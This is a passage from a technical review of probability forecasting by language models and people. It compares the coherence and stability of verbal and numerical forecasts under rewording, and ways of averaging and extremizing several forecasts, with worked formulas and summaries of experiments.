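| Opposites | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Same forecast for rewordings | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Total probability | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Repairing forecasts for opposite questions almost eliminated contradictions between them but made the forecasts less accurate and less coherent overall. Paleka and colleagues conclude that repairs don't reliably improve accuracy or coherence on other rules. That is fair in general, but the repair based on total probability looks more promising than their conclusion suggests, since average violations of all ten rules fell. Accuracy also improved, though this may come from combining several forecasts rather than from coherence itself.

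Removing a contradiction between two forecasts can make one of them less accurate, because the mathematical guarantee of improvement covers only their combined error. Suppose a repair changes forecasts of 70% and 40% for opposite events to 65% and 35%. If the first event happens, the total squared error falls from 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 to 0.245. If it doesn't, the total falls from 0.85 to 0.845. But if the first event happens, the squared error of the first forecast alone rises from 0.09 to 0.1225. When a model forecasts an event better than its opposite, averaging the two can make the better forecast worse.

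Repairing inconsistent forecasts could work better if the repair took account of which forecast had stronger reasons. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* with GPT-5.1, which could search the web. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the opposite question, a chain of broader and narrower questions and, where possible, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. GPT-5.1's forecasts for a question and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the root-mean-square error in their total was 22 percentage points. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, to produce a new forecast from all the related forecasts and the reasoning behind them.

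On questions from ForecastBench, this method cut the three kinds of contradiction by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the written reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent values removed every contradiction and improved the score by 2.8%. Yuan, Alur and colleagues correctly warn that this repair can reduce accuracy in principle, but it didn't in their test. Averaging ten forecasts for the same question improved the score by 6.6%, so much of the benefit was available without addressing coherence.

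The researchers train the model to assign accurate probabilities to the tokens "Yes" and "No", then calculate this system's final forecasts from those probabilities. The model does not state the forecasts in words or numbers.

### What counts as a contradiction in words

If a model calls an event "likely" and its opposite "unlikely", the two words match perfectly, even though the older human averages for them add up to only 85%. The size of this apparent contradiction depends on the table:

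| Source of the numbers | "Likely" | "Unlikely" | Total | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human studies pooled by Duan and colleagues | 65.5% | 19.8% | 85.3% | 0.028 |
| A 2015 survey used by Sileo and Moens | 70% | 20% | 90% | 0.013 |
| Medians from Kucharski's quiz | 75% | 20% | 95% | 0.004 |
| Midpoints of the US intelligence scale | 67.5% | 32.5% | 100% | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.01, the same pair of words fails with the first two tables and passes with the others. The total can also exceed 100%, as in Kent's table, where "probable" and "probably not" add up to 105%. The size of the error also varies between pairs of words. In the studies that Duan and colleagues pooled, "somewhat likely" and "somewhat unlikely" add up to 90%, and "very likely" and "very unlikely" to 97%.

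The table isn't necessarily the cause of the inconsistency. If a model means 65.5% by "likely", the opposite event has a probability of 34.5%, which is closer to "somewhat unlikely" (31%) than to "unlikely". A model that chooses each word by its usual human meaning should therefore avoid "unlikely", while one that treats "likely" and "unlikely" as exact opposites should use it. We can't tell from the two words alone which kind of model produced them.

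A fitted table can remove the false contradiction, without assuming that the two words are symmetrical, if the researcher asks every question both ways. Suppose a model always calls the opposite of a "likely" event "unlikely", and vice versa. Exactly one event in each pair happens, so if 70% of the "likely" events happen, 30% of the "unlikely" ones do. In a table fitted to both versions of each question, the probabilities for the two words will therefore add up to 100%.

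### Three ways to test words

A researcher could also use the ranges of an official scale instead of single numbers. Two word forecasts then contradict each other only if no numbers within their ranges satisfy the rule. On the US scale, "likely" covers 55–80% and "unlikely" covers 20–45%, so the pair passes because the words could stand for 70% and 30%.

However, ranges can hide contradictions. A model whose underlying estimates are 78% for an event and 42% for its opposite would also answer "likely" and "unlikely". Those estimates add up to 120%, and their violation is 0.047, nearly five times the threshold. Because the ranges are 25 points wide, the underlying estimates behind this pair of words could total anywhere from 75% to 125%. Using the midpoints would also miss the contradiction, since they add up to 100%.

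The least demanding test uses only the ranking of the probability words from least to most likely. It can check that "A and B" doesn't get a higher-ranked word than A, that "A or B" doesn't get a lower-ranked one, and that an event and its opposite aren't both on the same side of "even chance". For the law of total probability, it can check that the word for the overall forecast is within the range of the two conditional ones. This test doesn't need a table that converts words to numbers, but it ignores the size of any difference.

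The three tests often disagree, as these examples on the US scale show:

| Forecasts | Order | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event is "likely" and its opposite "unlikely" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Two rivals for the same office are both "likely" to win | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| A win by at least one point is "unlikely", but a win by at least five is a "roughly even chance" | Fail | Pass | Fail |
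| Talks are "likely"; a ceasefire is "very likely" with talks, "unlikely" without them and "very likely" overall | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In the third example, the forecasts pass the range test only because the two ranges meet at 45%, so both forecasts could be exactly 45%. The order test is better here, because a forecaster who considered the events equally probable would normally use the same word for both.

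In the last example, the midpoints imply that the ceasefire has a 0.675 × 0.875 + 0.325 × 0.325 ≈ 70% chance overall, well below the 87.5% midpoint of "very likely". This could be a real contradiction, or it could come from a coherent forecaster who puts the chance of talks at 79% and the chance of a ceasefire at 94% with talks and 44% without them. Those numbers imply an overall chance of about 83%, which is "very likely" on the US scale.

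Scoring words by their midpoints can leave a gap even when the forecaster picks the best available word. If the forecaster had called the ceasefire "likely" overall, the gap between 67.5% and 70% would be 0.10 in log-odds, which is more than the average gap for GPT-6.1 Sol's numerical answers in Potash's test. Midpoint scoring would therefore make words look less coherent than numbers even if the underlying judgments were the same.

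To compare the two formats fairly, researchers would convert the model's numerical forecasts into the same words before testing them for coherence. If a model gives 78% and 42%, they would replace these with "likely" and "unlikely" and apply the same tests as for forecasts originally given in words. Any remaining difference would come from how the model answers in each format rather than from the coarser scale of the words.

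### The experiment that would settle the question

No known study checks a model's word forecasts against these rules. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* measures the numbers models assign to isolated words, with no events to forecast. Potash uses words in the evidence but requires numerical answers.

The experiment would be easy to run with existing sets of related questions. A researcher could take 500 forecasting questions and generate, for each one, its opposite, an "and" question and an "or" question that combine it with a related event, and the conditional questions needed for the law of total probability. The model would answer every question twice in separate conversations, once with a number and once with a word from the US scale, whose ranges would be printed in the prompt. Repeating a sample of the questions would show how many contradictions come from random variation between answers.

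The researcher would then apply all three tests to the words and to the numbers converted into words. If about 40% of the sets failed a test in each format, the difference between the failure rates would have a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points, so the experiment could reliably detect a 10-point difference. For the test with single values, it would be better to use a table fitted to half of the questions, in both their original and opposite versions, than a human table.

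Questions about combinations and conditions would be more revealing than questions about opposites. A model can answer "unlikely" as the opposite of "likely" without estimating any probability, especially if it sees both questions in the same conversation. It has no such shortcut for choosing the right word for the overall chance of a ceasefire that is "very likely" if talks open and "unlikely" if they don't. The researcher should also measure how well the word forecasts distinguish events that happen from those that don't, since coherent forecasts can still be useless.

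## Stability when the question or prompt is reworded

A model's forecast can change when the question is reworded, even if the event and the evidence stay the same. For example, a prompt may ask whether a ceasefire will "hold until spring" or "still be in force when spring begins", and may request a "probability" or a "certainty", on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because the software usually picks its words partly at random. Researchers need to measure this random variation separately, or they will mistake it for an effect of the wording.

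Changing the request for confidence affects models' stated confidence much more than changing other instructions does. No published test shows whether models' forecasts are more stable in words or in numbers.

### The same prompt asked twice

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured random variation as part of a larger experiment on how models revise probabilities. The experiment used everyday scenes rather than forecasting questions. The model read an image caption and a statement about the scene, then gave the probability that the statement was true. In separate conversations, it answered again after reading one extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The experiment covered 15 combinations of model and settings, with 120 or 240 scenes for each.

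For 20 of the scenes, Jhang asked every question twice. The two answers to the same prompt differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Jhang warns that answers from the two small models are too noisy to interpret individually.

This variation makes forecasts less accurate, just as random errors in translating words do. If a model gives M different forecasts f₁, f₂ and so on for the same event, with average f̄ and outcome o, then:

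average Brier score = (f̄ − o)² + (1/M) × Σ (fⱼ − f̄)²

The last term is the variance of the forecasts. Suppose a model answers 60%, 70% and 80%, and the event happens. Its three Brier scores average 0.0967, which is the 0.09 it would get by answering 70% every time plus the variance of 0.0067. For two independent answers to the same prompt, the variance is half the mean squared difference. The variation in Qwen3-8B's answers would therefore raise its expected Brier score by at least 0.096² / 2 ≈ 0.005, compared with about 0.0003 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

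Asking for words doesn't remove random variation, since some small models used two or three different phrases for the same number in five tries.

### Rewording the event or the evidence

The best evidence on rewording real forecasting questions comes from Paleka and colleagues, who measured how far a model's forecasts differed when a question was reworded. GPT-4o-mini's average inconsistency score on news questions was 0.013, equivalent to two forecasts about 11 percentage points apart near 50%. The score includes any random variation in the forecasts, so the effect of wording alone could be smaller.

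Rewording a prompt can also change its meaning, in which case the forecast should change too. Jhang introduced the extra sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The second phrase presents the sentence as a rumour, which is weaker evidence than a fact, so a sensible reader would usually change their forecast less.

With the first version, the average movement in the expected direction was between 16 and 29 points, depending on the model. The second version reduced this movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups. For the other two, GPT-OSS-120B and the small Qwen3.5-4B, the movement was about the same with both versions.

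In all seven set-ups for which Jhang makes this comparison, the models' answers also moved in the wrong direction more often when the prompt said "someone said" than when it stated the claim as fact, so the models weren't simply discounting the rumour. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of such reversals rose from 8% to 12.5%. In one case, Gemma 4 26B gave a statement about two college football players a probability of 80%. This fell to 0% when the prompt stated as fact that the players were all 10 years old, but rose to 100% when "someone said" so. Jhang suggests that the model dismissed the rumour as incompatible with college football, but that wouldn't really explain why the probability rose to 100% instead of staying near 80%.

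The experiment has no human answers for comparison, so it can't establish whether the models discounted rumours by the right amount. But it shows that researchers should check that a rewording keeps the meaning before they count a changed forecast as instability.

### Rewording the request for a probability

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and several Qwen and OLMo models, on 1,000 factual questions from each of four question sets. Each model answered a question and then, given a second prompt, stated its confidence in the answer. The researchers turned off the random choice of words, so nearly all the variation should come from the prompts.

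Their robustness score is:

robustness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ sᵢ

Here N is the number of questions and sᵢ is the standard deviation of the model's confidences for question i under different prompts. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly named the frog in a children's television series. When asked for its confidence in seven different ways, it gave 90%, 90%, 70%, 70%, 70%, 5% and 95%. The standard deviation is 0.28, so the robustness for this question is 0.72.

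The score is less impressive than it looks, because a standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1 can't exceed 0.5. The lowest possible robustness is therefore 0.5, and random confidences would score about 0.73.

Xia and colleagues first varied only the instruction for answering the question, using ten versions such as "Answer the question with minimal words". Then they varied only the request for a confidence. The table shows the average standard deviation of the confidences:

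| Question set | Answer instruction varied | Confidence request varied |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.5 points | 9.3 points |
| PopQA | 1.6 | 10.5 |
| SciQ | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| TriviaQA | 1.5 | 7.9 |
| Average | 1.4 | 8.7 |

The averages correspond to robustness scores of 0.986 and 0.913. If forecasts varied as much as in the second case, the average Brier score would rise by at least 0.087² ≈ 0.008.

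The difference between the columns is unsurprising, because when only the answer instruction changes, the model usually gives the same answer and then receives the same request for a confidence. The first column also leaves out prompts that led to a different answer, about a third of the total on PopQA. Forecasting avoids this complication because the prompt doesn't change which event the probability refers to.

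The seven requests for a confidence changed three things:

| Change | Versions |
|---|---|
| Scale | A probability from 0 to 1, from 0% to 100%, or from 0 to 10 |
| Key term | "Probability", "confidence" or "certainty" |
| Words | One of 13 expressions from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", or the letter of one of them |

The confidences stayed more closely correlated when only the scale or the key term changed than when the model had to answer in words. (The "certainty" request, as printed, also asks for a number from 0 to 10, so it may have changed both the term and the scale.) Larger models were more robust than those with up to 32 billion parameters, which had particular trouble when they had to choose a letter. A version of the paper with nine models gives robustness scores of 0.945 for GPT-4o and 0.751 for OLMo-2 7B, which is barely better than random.

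The experiment doesn't show that words are less stable than numbers. The low correlations are between word answers and number answers, so they could come from either format or from the conversion between them. For example, the researchers converted "Almost Certain" to 95%. A model that assigned an event a probability of 100% every time would write 100% for the five numerical requests and get 95% for the other two. Its answers would have a standard deviation of 2.3 points even though the probability it assigned never changed. To find out which format is more stable, researchers would need to test several rewordings within each.

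### How much forecasting prompts change accuracy

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* tests how changes to the prompt affect forecasts of real events. Schoenegger and colleagues gave 100 ForecastBench questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. All the questions had outcomes in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. A plain prompt asked for a percentage, and another 37 prompts added or changed an instruction. The table shows some of the effects on the Brier score, where a negative change is an improvement, and how far the forecasts were from 50% on average.

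| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 13.4 points |
| Think of how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Repeat the question first | −0.006 | 13.8 |
| "This is very important to my career" | +0.004 | 13.4 |
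| Avoid favouring round numbers | +0.011 | 14.1 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning (start with a prior and update it) | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 | 17.5 |

Only the last two effects were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing so many prompts, and both made forecasts worse. In a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and between models, three prompts also significantly improved forecasts, including the ones about similar cases and historical frequency.

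The result for round numbers makes sense, because rounding calibrated forecasts to multiples of ten worsens the score by only about 0.0008. Even a prompt that completely removed the habit could hardly improve the score. The standard error of the measured effect was about 0.005, far too large to detect such a gain. The apparent harm of 0.011 could easily be chance.

The Bayesian prompt made forecasts much more extreme, which is risky for models with Brier scores of around 0.21. But the more extreme forecasts can't fully explain the prompt's poor result, because step-by-step reasoning made forecasts nearly as extreme as the "propose several answers" prompt did, yet seemed to help slightly.

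Individual forecasts were much less stable than the averages. In the simpler analysis, the sentence about the user's career changed the average Brier score by 0.000, but the standard deviation of the change was 0.091. Near 50%, moving a forecast by one point changes its Brier score by about 0.01, so individual forecasts typically moved by about 9 points. The researchers had set the models' randomness to its minimum, so the irrelevant sentence probably caused most of this movement. A change to the prompt can therefore matter a great deal to someone who needs one forecast, even if it doesn't affect overall accuracy.

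In a follow-up, the researchers tested 18 longer prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Only one prompt had a significant effect, and it was again harmful. This prompt, written by superforecasters, included requests for odds and for related statements, and it raised the Brier score by 0.023. On the same 100 questions, forecasts averaged 50% with this prompt and 38% with one that combined historical frequency with similar cases.

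Many of these prompts suggest a different way of thinking, so they aren't pure rewordings. None of the prompts asked for a forecast in words, and the models are about two years old. The results support testing a forecasting prompt before using it, but they are weak evidence of how stable the best current models are.

### Why raw stability scores mislead

Suppose a small change in wording moves a model's underlying estimate from 59% to 61%. On the NATO scale, "even chance" covers 40–60% and "likely" covers 60–90%, so the word changes. If a researcher converts each word to the midpoint of its range, the forecast jumps from 50% to 75%. If another rewording moves the estimate from 62% to 88%, the word is "likely" both times, so the forecast seems stable.

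Whether words seem more or less stable than numbers therefore depends on the measure. Suppose a rewording raises every estimate by 2 points, the estimates are evenly spread, and each word covers 20 points. Leaving aside the ends of the scale, one estimate in ten crosses a boundary, and its midpoint moves by 20 points:

| Measure of change | Numbers | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts that stay the same | 0% | 90% |
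| Average change | 2 points | 2 points |
| Root-mean-square change | 2 points | 6.3 points |

Forecasts in words look more stable than numerical ones when we count identical answers, but less stable when we square the changes. The average change treats the two formats equally here, but doesn't solve the problem in general. The robustness score used by Xia and colleagues would also treat them equally with only two wordings, because it then depends on the average change. But with many wordings whose estimates are spread evenly over less than one category, the average standard deviation would be about 36% larger for words, even if the underlying estimates were the same.

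Numbers have a milder version of the same problem. A model that writes only multiples of five turns 57% into 55% and 58% into 60%. Rounding can also hide real changes. In Jhang's experiment, 16–29% of the extra sentences left the two small models' single-number answers unchanged, possibly because the old and new estimates rounded to the same number.

### Stable but uninformative forecasts

Stability, like coherence, doesn't make forecasts useful by itself. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions on which half the answers were right on average. Always stating 50% gave perfect stability and an expected calibration error of zero, but an AUROC of only 0.5, no better than chance.

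A model that writes "95%" for nearly everything will score well on robustness whatever the prompt, and real models are closer to this than their scores suggest. On the PopQA questions, stated confidence had a robustness of 0.98 when the answer instruction varied, but an AUROC of only 0.66 for separating right answers from wrong ones. Across the models and all ten ways of estimating confidence in the study, more robust estimates tended to separate the two slightly less well (rank correlation −0.33).

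Jhang's data are more useful for comparison because they show both how much answers vary at random and how much they respond to evidence. Besides a single number, Jhang asked for five estimates with weights and took their weighted average. The table shows the average difference between two answers to the same prompt, and the average difference between answers given after a sentence that supports the statement and answers given after one that undermines it.

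| Model and format | Difference on repeating | Gap due to evidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one number | 9.6 points | 37.2 points | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, five numbers | 7.7 | 21.4 | 2.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, one number | 7.7 | 40.1 | 5.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, five numbers | 9.5 | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, one number | 2.3 | 50.6 | 22 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, five numbers | 2.0 | 45.6 | 23 |

Asking for five numbers makes Qwen3-8B's answers more stable across repeated prompts, but they also respond much less to evidence, so the ratio gets worse. For OLMo-2-7B, stability and the ratio both get worse. The format makes little difference to GPT-6.1 Sol. These ratios are rough because the repeated prompts covered only 20 scenes, but they show why a format that works well for a strong model may not suit a weak one.

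Changing answers more often isn't necessarily better. With five numbers, OLMo-2-7B almost always changed its answer after new evidence, but about 40% of its answers moved in the wrong direction, up from 16% with one number.

### A fair comparison of words and numbers

A fair test would change one thing at a time. For each of 500 forecasting questions, a researcher could describe the event in three different wordings and have people check that the same outcome would count as Yes in all of them. The researcher would also write three versions of the request in each format, words and numbers, and repeat the original prompt three times. That makes nine answers per question in each format, or 9,000 in total.

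As in the proposed tests of calibration and coherence, the researcher would sort the numerical forecasts into the same categories as the words and fit a table to each format on half the questions. The researcher would also score the original numbers to measure how much the finer scale adds.

The formula for repeated forecasts puts stability and accuracy in the same unit. For each format, the average Brier score is the sum of the average forecast's score and the variance between wordings. Subtracting the variance between repeated answers to the same wording leaves the error due to rewording. A forecaster who always answers 50% has no variance but still gets a poor total of 0.25, so this measure doesn't reward stability alone.

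The test should also include questions whose meaning changes in a known direction. If one version asks whether a treaty will take effect by March and another asks whether it will do so by June, the forecast for June should be at least as high. The researcher would count how often the forecasts in each format move the right way, the wrong way or not at all. When the later deadline adds only a few percentage points, a single word will often cover both forecasts, and the test would show how often the number rises while the word stays the same.

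## Combining several forecasts

Several numerical forecasts of the same event can be combined with a simple formula, though there is some disagreement about which formula to use. Verbal forecasts have to be converted to numbers first or combined by intuition. People who combine them by intuition often end up more confident than any of the forecasters they consulted.

### Averaging numbers

Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 90%. The mean is 73% and the median is 70%. Another option is to average the log-odds and convert the result back to a probability:

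L = (1/N) × Σ log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)), then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The three log-odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 2.20. They average 1.15, which is a probability of 76%.

These methods differ mainly in how much weight they give to an extreme forecast. If the third forecaster had said 99% instead of 90%, the median would stay at 70%, the mean would rise to 76% and the log-odds average would rise to 88%. Giving the extreme forecast more weight helps if the forecaster is well informed but hurts if they are careless. In a log-odds average, a single forecast of 0% or 100% would determine the result, so researchers cap such forecasts before averaging, as they do before temperature scaling.

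Averaging helps even when nobody knows which forecaster is best. The mean forecast scores better than the forecasters do on average, by an amount equal to the variance of their forecasts. This follows from the formula for repeated forecasts in the section on stability. Here the improvement is 0.016 whether or not the event happens, though the best of the three forecasters may still beat the mean.

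Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds seem to give similar results for repeated forecasts from one model. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) ran the same forecasting system several times on 400 questions from ForecastBench. Averaging more runs improved the score, and averaging log-odds did slightly better than averaging probabilities.

### Pushing the average away from 50%

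Many researchers also extremize the combined forecast, which means moving it further from 50%. They usually do this by multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1. In the example, a factor of 1.5 raises the log-odds from 1.15 to 1.725 and the forecast from 76% to 85%. This is the same formula as temperature scaling with β = 1.5.

In *Two reasons to make aggregated probability forecasts more extreme* (2014), Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for moving a combined forecast further from 50%. The first is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. A forecaster whose best estimate should be 95% can err upwards by at most 5 points but downwards by far more, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median mostly avoids this problem. The second reason, which applies to every kind of average, is that sensible forecasters keep their estimates closer to 50% because they know they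 are missing information, but the group as a whole is missing less than any of its members.

Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of different forecasts, each perfectly calibrated, is always underconfident. A forecast that used everyone's information would vary from question to question at least as much as the most variable individual forecast, but an average always varies less than that. In their simplest example, several forecasters each say 90% based on different evidence. The combined evidence must justify more than 90%, but the mean and the median are both 90%.

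How much more depends on how far the evidence overlaps. If the forecasts are calibrated and the pieces of evidence are independent of each other given the outcome, Bayes' rule gives:

log-odds(combined) = log-odds(base rate) + Σ [log-odds(pᵢ) − log-odds(base rate)]

The base rate is the probability before anyone looks at the evidence. When it is 50%, its log-odds are zero, and the log-odds of forecasters with independent evidence add up. For forecasts of 60%, 70% and 90%, they total 3.45, a probability of 97%. This is the same as extremizing the average log-odds by a factor of 3, the number of forecasters. If all three had read the same article and differed only through random error, the right factor would be about 1. Choosing a factor of 1.5 therefore means guessing that their evidence overlaps a good deal. It improves the expected Brier score if events like this one happen more than about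 80% of the time, the midpoint between the 76% forecast before extremizing and the 85% forecast after.

The formula also shows that 50% is often the wrong starting point. Satopää and Ungar describe a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. Ordinary extremizing, which moves forecasts away from 50%, would lower this to 22% with a factor of 1.5. But the forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so the forecast should go up. Extremizing away from 20% by the same factor gives 36%.

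Extremizing a language model's forecasts by a fixed factor can make them worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan and colleagues multiplied the log-odds of GPT-5.1's averaged forecasts by √3 (about 1.73), on the theory that models hedge towards 50%. The Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Forecasts for an event and its opposite should total 100%, and the squared error in these totals rose by 61% because extremizing magnifies any contradiction near the middle of the scale. For example, forecasts of 60% and 55% for an event and its opposite become 67% and 59%.

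One likely reason for the poor result is that repeated forecasts from one model share most of their information, so extremizing has little unshared information to recover. The factor was also fixed in advance. Fitting it to past forecasts would be better, as would accepting a factor below 1 if the model is overconfident.

### Three ways to combine words

Suppose three forecasters say "likely", "likely" and "very likely". The simplest method of combining these is to put the words in order and take the middle one, which is "likely". This requires agreement about which word is stronger, but not a translation table. It works less well with an even number of forecasters, since there may be no word halfway between the middle two.

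The second method is to translate the words into numbers and average those. The result depends on the table:

| Source of the numbers | "Likely" | "Very likely" | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human studies pooled by Duan and colleagues | 65.5% | 85% | 72% |
| Midpoints of the US intelligence scale | 67.5% | 87.5% | 74% |
| Kucharski's quiz, with "highly likely" for "very likely" | 72.6% | 85.3% | 77% |
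| Midpoints of the IPCC scale | 83% | 95% | 87% |

The quiz figures are the averages that Thimons tabulates. The choice of table changes the combined forecast by 15 points, more than the choice between the mean and the log-odds average usually does. Converting the combined forecast back into a word gives "likely" on both official scales and loses the third forecaster's stronger opinion, so it's better to keep the number. Extremizing can also change the word. A factor of 1.5 raises the 74% from the US scale to 83%, which is "very likely".

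Averaging several forecasts can reduce the error introduced by translating words into numbers. If each forecaster's meaning differs from the translation table by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points, the extra Brier penalty is 0.01 for one forecaster and about 0.0033 for the average of three. Averaging can also express finer differences than a single word, since three forecasters choosing between "likely" and "very likely" can produce four different averages. Neither benefit is available if the forecasters are copies of one model that always answers "likely" and always uses it for the same probability. Averaging even a hundred copies would leave the translation error unchanged, and only a table fitted to that model's past forecasts would remove it.

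The third method is to average membership functions, the curves that show how well each probability fits a word. The curve for "likely" below is the one from the earlier worked example, and the one for "very likely" is another made-up example:

| Probability | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Very likely" | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
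| Average of the three forecasts | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Lowest of the three forecasts | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

The averaged curve peaks at 80% and has a weighted average of 77%. Converting each word to its own weighted average and taking the mean gives 78%, so averaging the curves hardly changes the answer here. The averaged curve also shows how much the forecasters disagree. If one said "likely" and another "unlikely", the curve would have two humps, and a reader could see that the forecasters were split rather than agreed on something near 50%.

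The last row of the table shows a rule from fuzzy logic, a branch of mathematics that deals with vague categories. The rule treats the forecasts as joined by "and" and gives each probability the lowest of its memberships, so a probability that fits one forecaster's word badly gets a low combined membership even if it fits the others well. The rule fails when forecasters disagree, because few probabilities fit both "likely" and "unlikely" even slightly.

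### How people combine words and numbers

Wallsten and Budescu describe two experiments that compared these rules with how people combine phrases, one by Zwick and colleagues in 1988 and one by Budescu and colleagues in 1990. The researchers measured membership functions for single phrases and for pairs. The results ruled out every fuzzy-logic rule and supported averaging, though people differed greatly and systematically, and no single kind of average fit everyone. A later experiment by Wallsten and colleagues found that averaging also predicted people's decisions fairly well.

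People often combine verbal forecasts differently from numeric ones. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) reports eight studies with 7,334 participants. Participants who heard the same number from two advisers mostly settled on that number, but when both advisers said "likely", participants were more inclined to conclude that the event was "very likely". Averaging the two forecasts would have given "likely". The effect appeared with real and hypothetical events, with probabilities above and below 50%, and whether participants saw the forecasts together or one after the other. It also influenced what participants later bought.

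Mislavsky and Gaertig described this as a move towards certainty. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, thought that the direction of the phrase mattered more than its probability. A phrase's direction is whether it draws attention to the possibility that something will happen, as "a chance" does even when the chance is small, or to the possibility that it won't, as "not completely certain" does even when it probably will. The earlier studies had used only phrases such as "rather likely" and "rather unlikely", in which the direction matches the probability.

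Their first experiment separated the two. In it, 597 people rated how likely a company's shares were to rise, on a scale from 1 to 10, after one analyst's forecast and again after a second analyst had said exactly the same:

| Forecast | After one analyst | After both | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30–40% likely" | 4.77 | 5.32 | +0.55 |
| "60–70% likely" | 6.71 | 7.21 | +0.50 |
| "A chance" | 5.91 | 6.77 | +0.86 |
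| "Rather likely" | 7.03 | 8.04 | +1.01 |
| "Rather unlikely" | 4.15 | 3.49 | −0.66 |
| "Not completely certain" | 5.49 | 4.97 | −0.52 |

When other questions asked for a percentage, participants put "a chance" at 42% and "not completely certain" at 52%. Yet repeating "a chance" raised the ratings, while repeating "not completely certain" lowered them. However, people rated "a chance" above the middle of the 10-point scale when it described the shares. Even so, those who had first rated it at 5 or below never lowered their rating after hearing it again. This fits the explanation based on direction and is hard to reconcile with a general pull towards certainty.

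In this experiment, people's estimates rose when a second analyst repeated a forecast, even when the forecast was numeric ("30–40% likely"). Teigen and colleagues suggest that the word "likely" pushed the estimates up. They also note that the earlier studies printed the percentage ranges on the answer scale, so participants could easily tick the advisers' own figure.

The same pattern appeared, more weakly, when the two analysts disagreed. In an experiment with 920 people, some judged each forecast separately and others judged the pair. For verbal forecasts, the combined estimate was 4 points above the average of the separate estimates for "a chance" with "rather likely", and 6.4 points below it for "rather unlikely" with "not completely certain". For the numerical forecasts of 30–40% and 60–70%, it was 2.1 points above the average. People also thought that the analysts agreed when they used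 words and disagreed when they used numbers, even though "a chance" and "rather likely" are far apart in probability. Verbal forecasts can apparently hide a disagreement that readers ought to know about.

Most people don't move to a stronger or weaker phrase when the options are coarse. In the last experiment, 200 participants picked a phrase to sum up two identical forecasts. After hearing "a chance" twice, 64% kept "a chance", 28% moved up to "a fair chance" and 8% moved down to "a small chance". After hearing "not certain" twice, 88% kept it. The "likely and likely is very likely" tendency therefore shows up in averages, and a minority of people may produce much of it.

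### Whether people are right to go further

A reader can be right to give a more extreme forecast than either of two advisers. If the base rate is 50% and both advisers forecast 70% from independent evidence, the combined forecast should be about 84%. It should stay at 70% if both have read the same report.

Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, tested whether people make this distinction. Participants estimated a tennis team's chance of winning a doubles match from the forecasts of two scouts. Either both scouts had watched both players, or each had watched a different one, and the organizers had paired the players at random, so one player's skill gave no information about the other's. The scouts spoke in words to some participants and in numbers to others. The table shows how far people moved towards certainty after the second forecast, on a 9-point scale:

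| | Same evidence | Separate evidence | Numbers | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts agree (241 people) | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Scouts differ by one step (238 people) | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

People moved their estimates further when the scouts had separate evidence, as they should, and also when the forecasts were in words rather than numbers. They were about equally sensitive to separate evidence in both formats, although Strueder and Windschitl had expected the two effects to interact. Citing 2021 work by Mandel and colleagues, Strueder and Windschitl had reasoned that people know how to average two numbers and may do it automatically, but have no such obvious arithmetic for two words, which might leave more room to think about the evidence.

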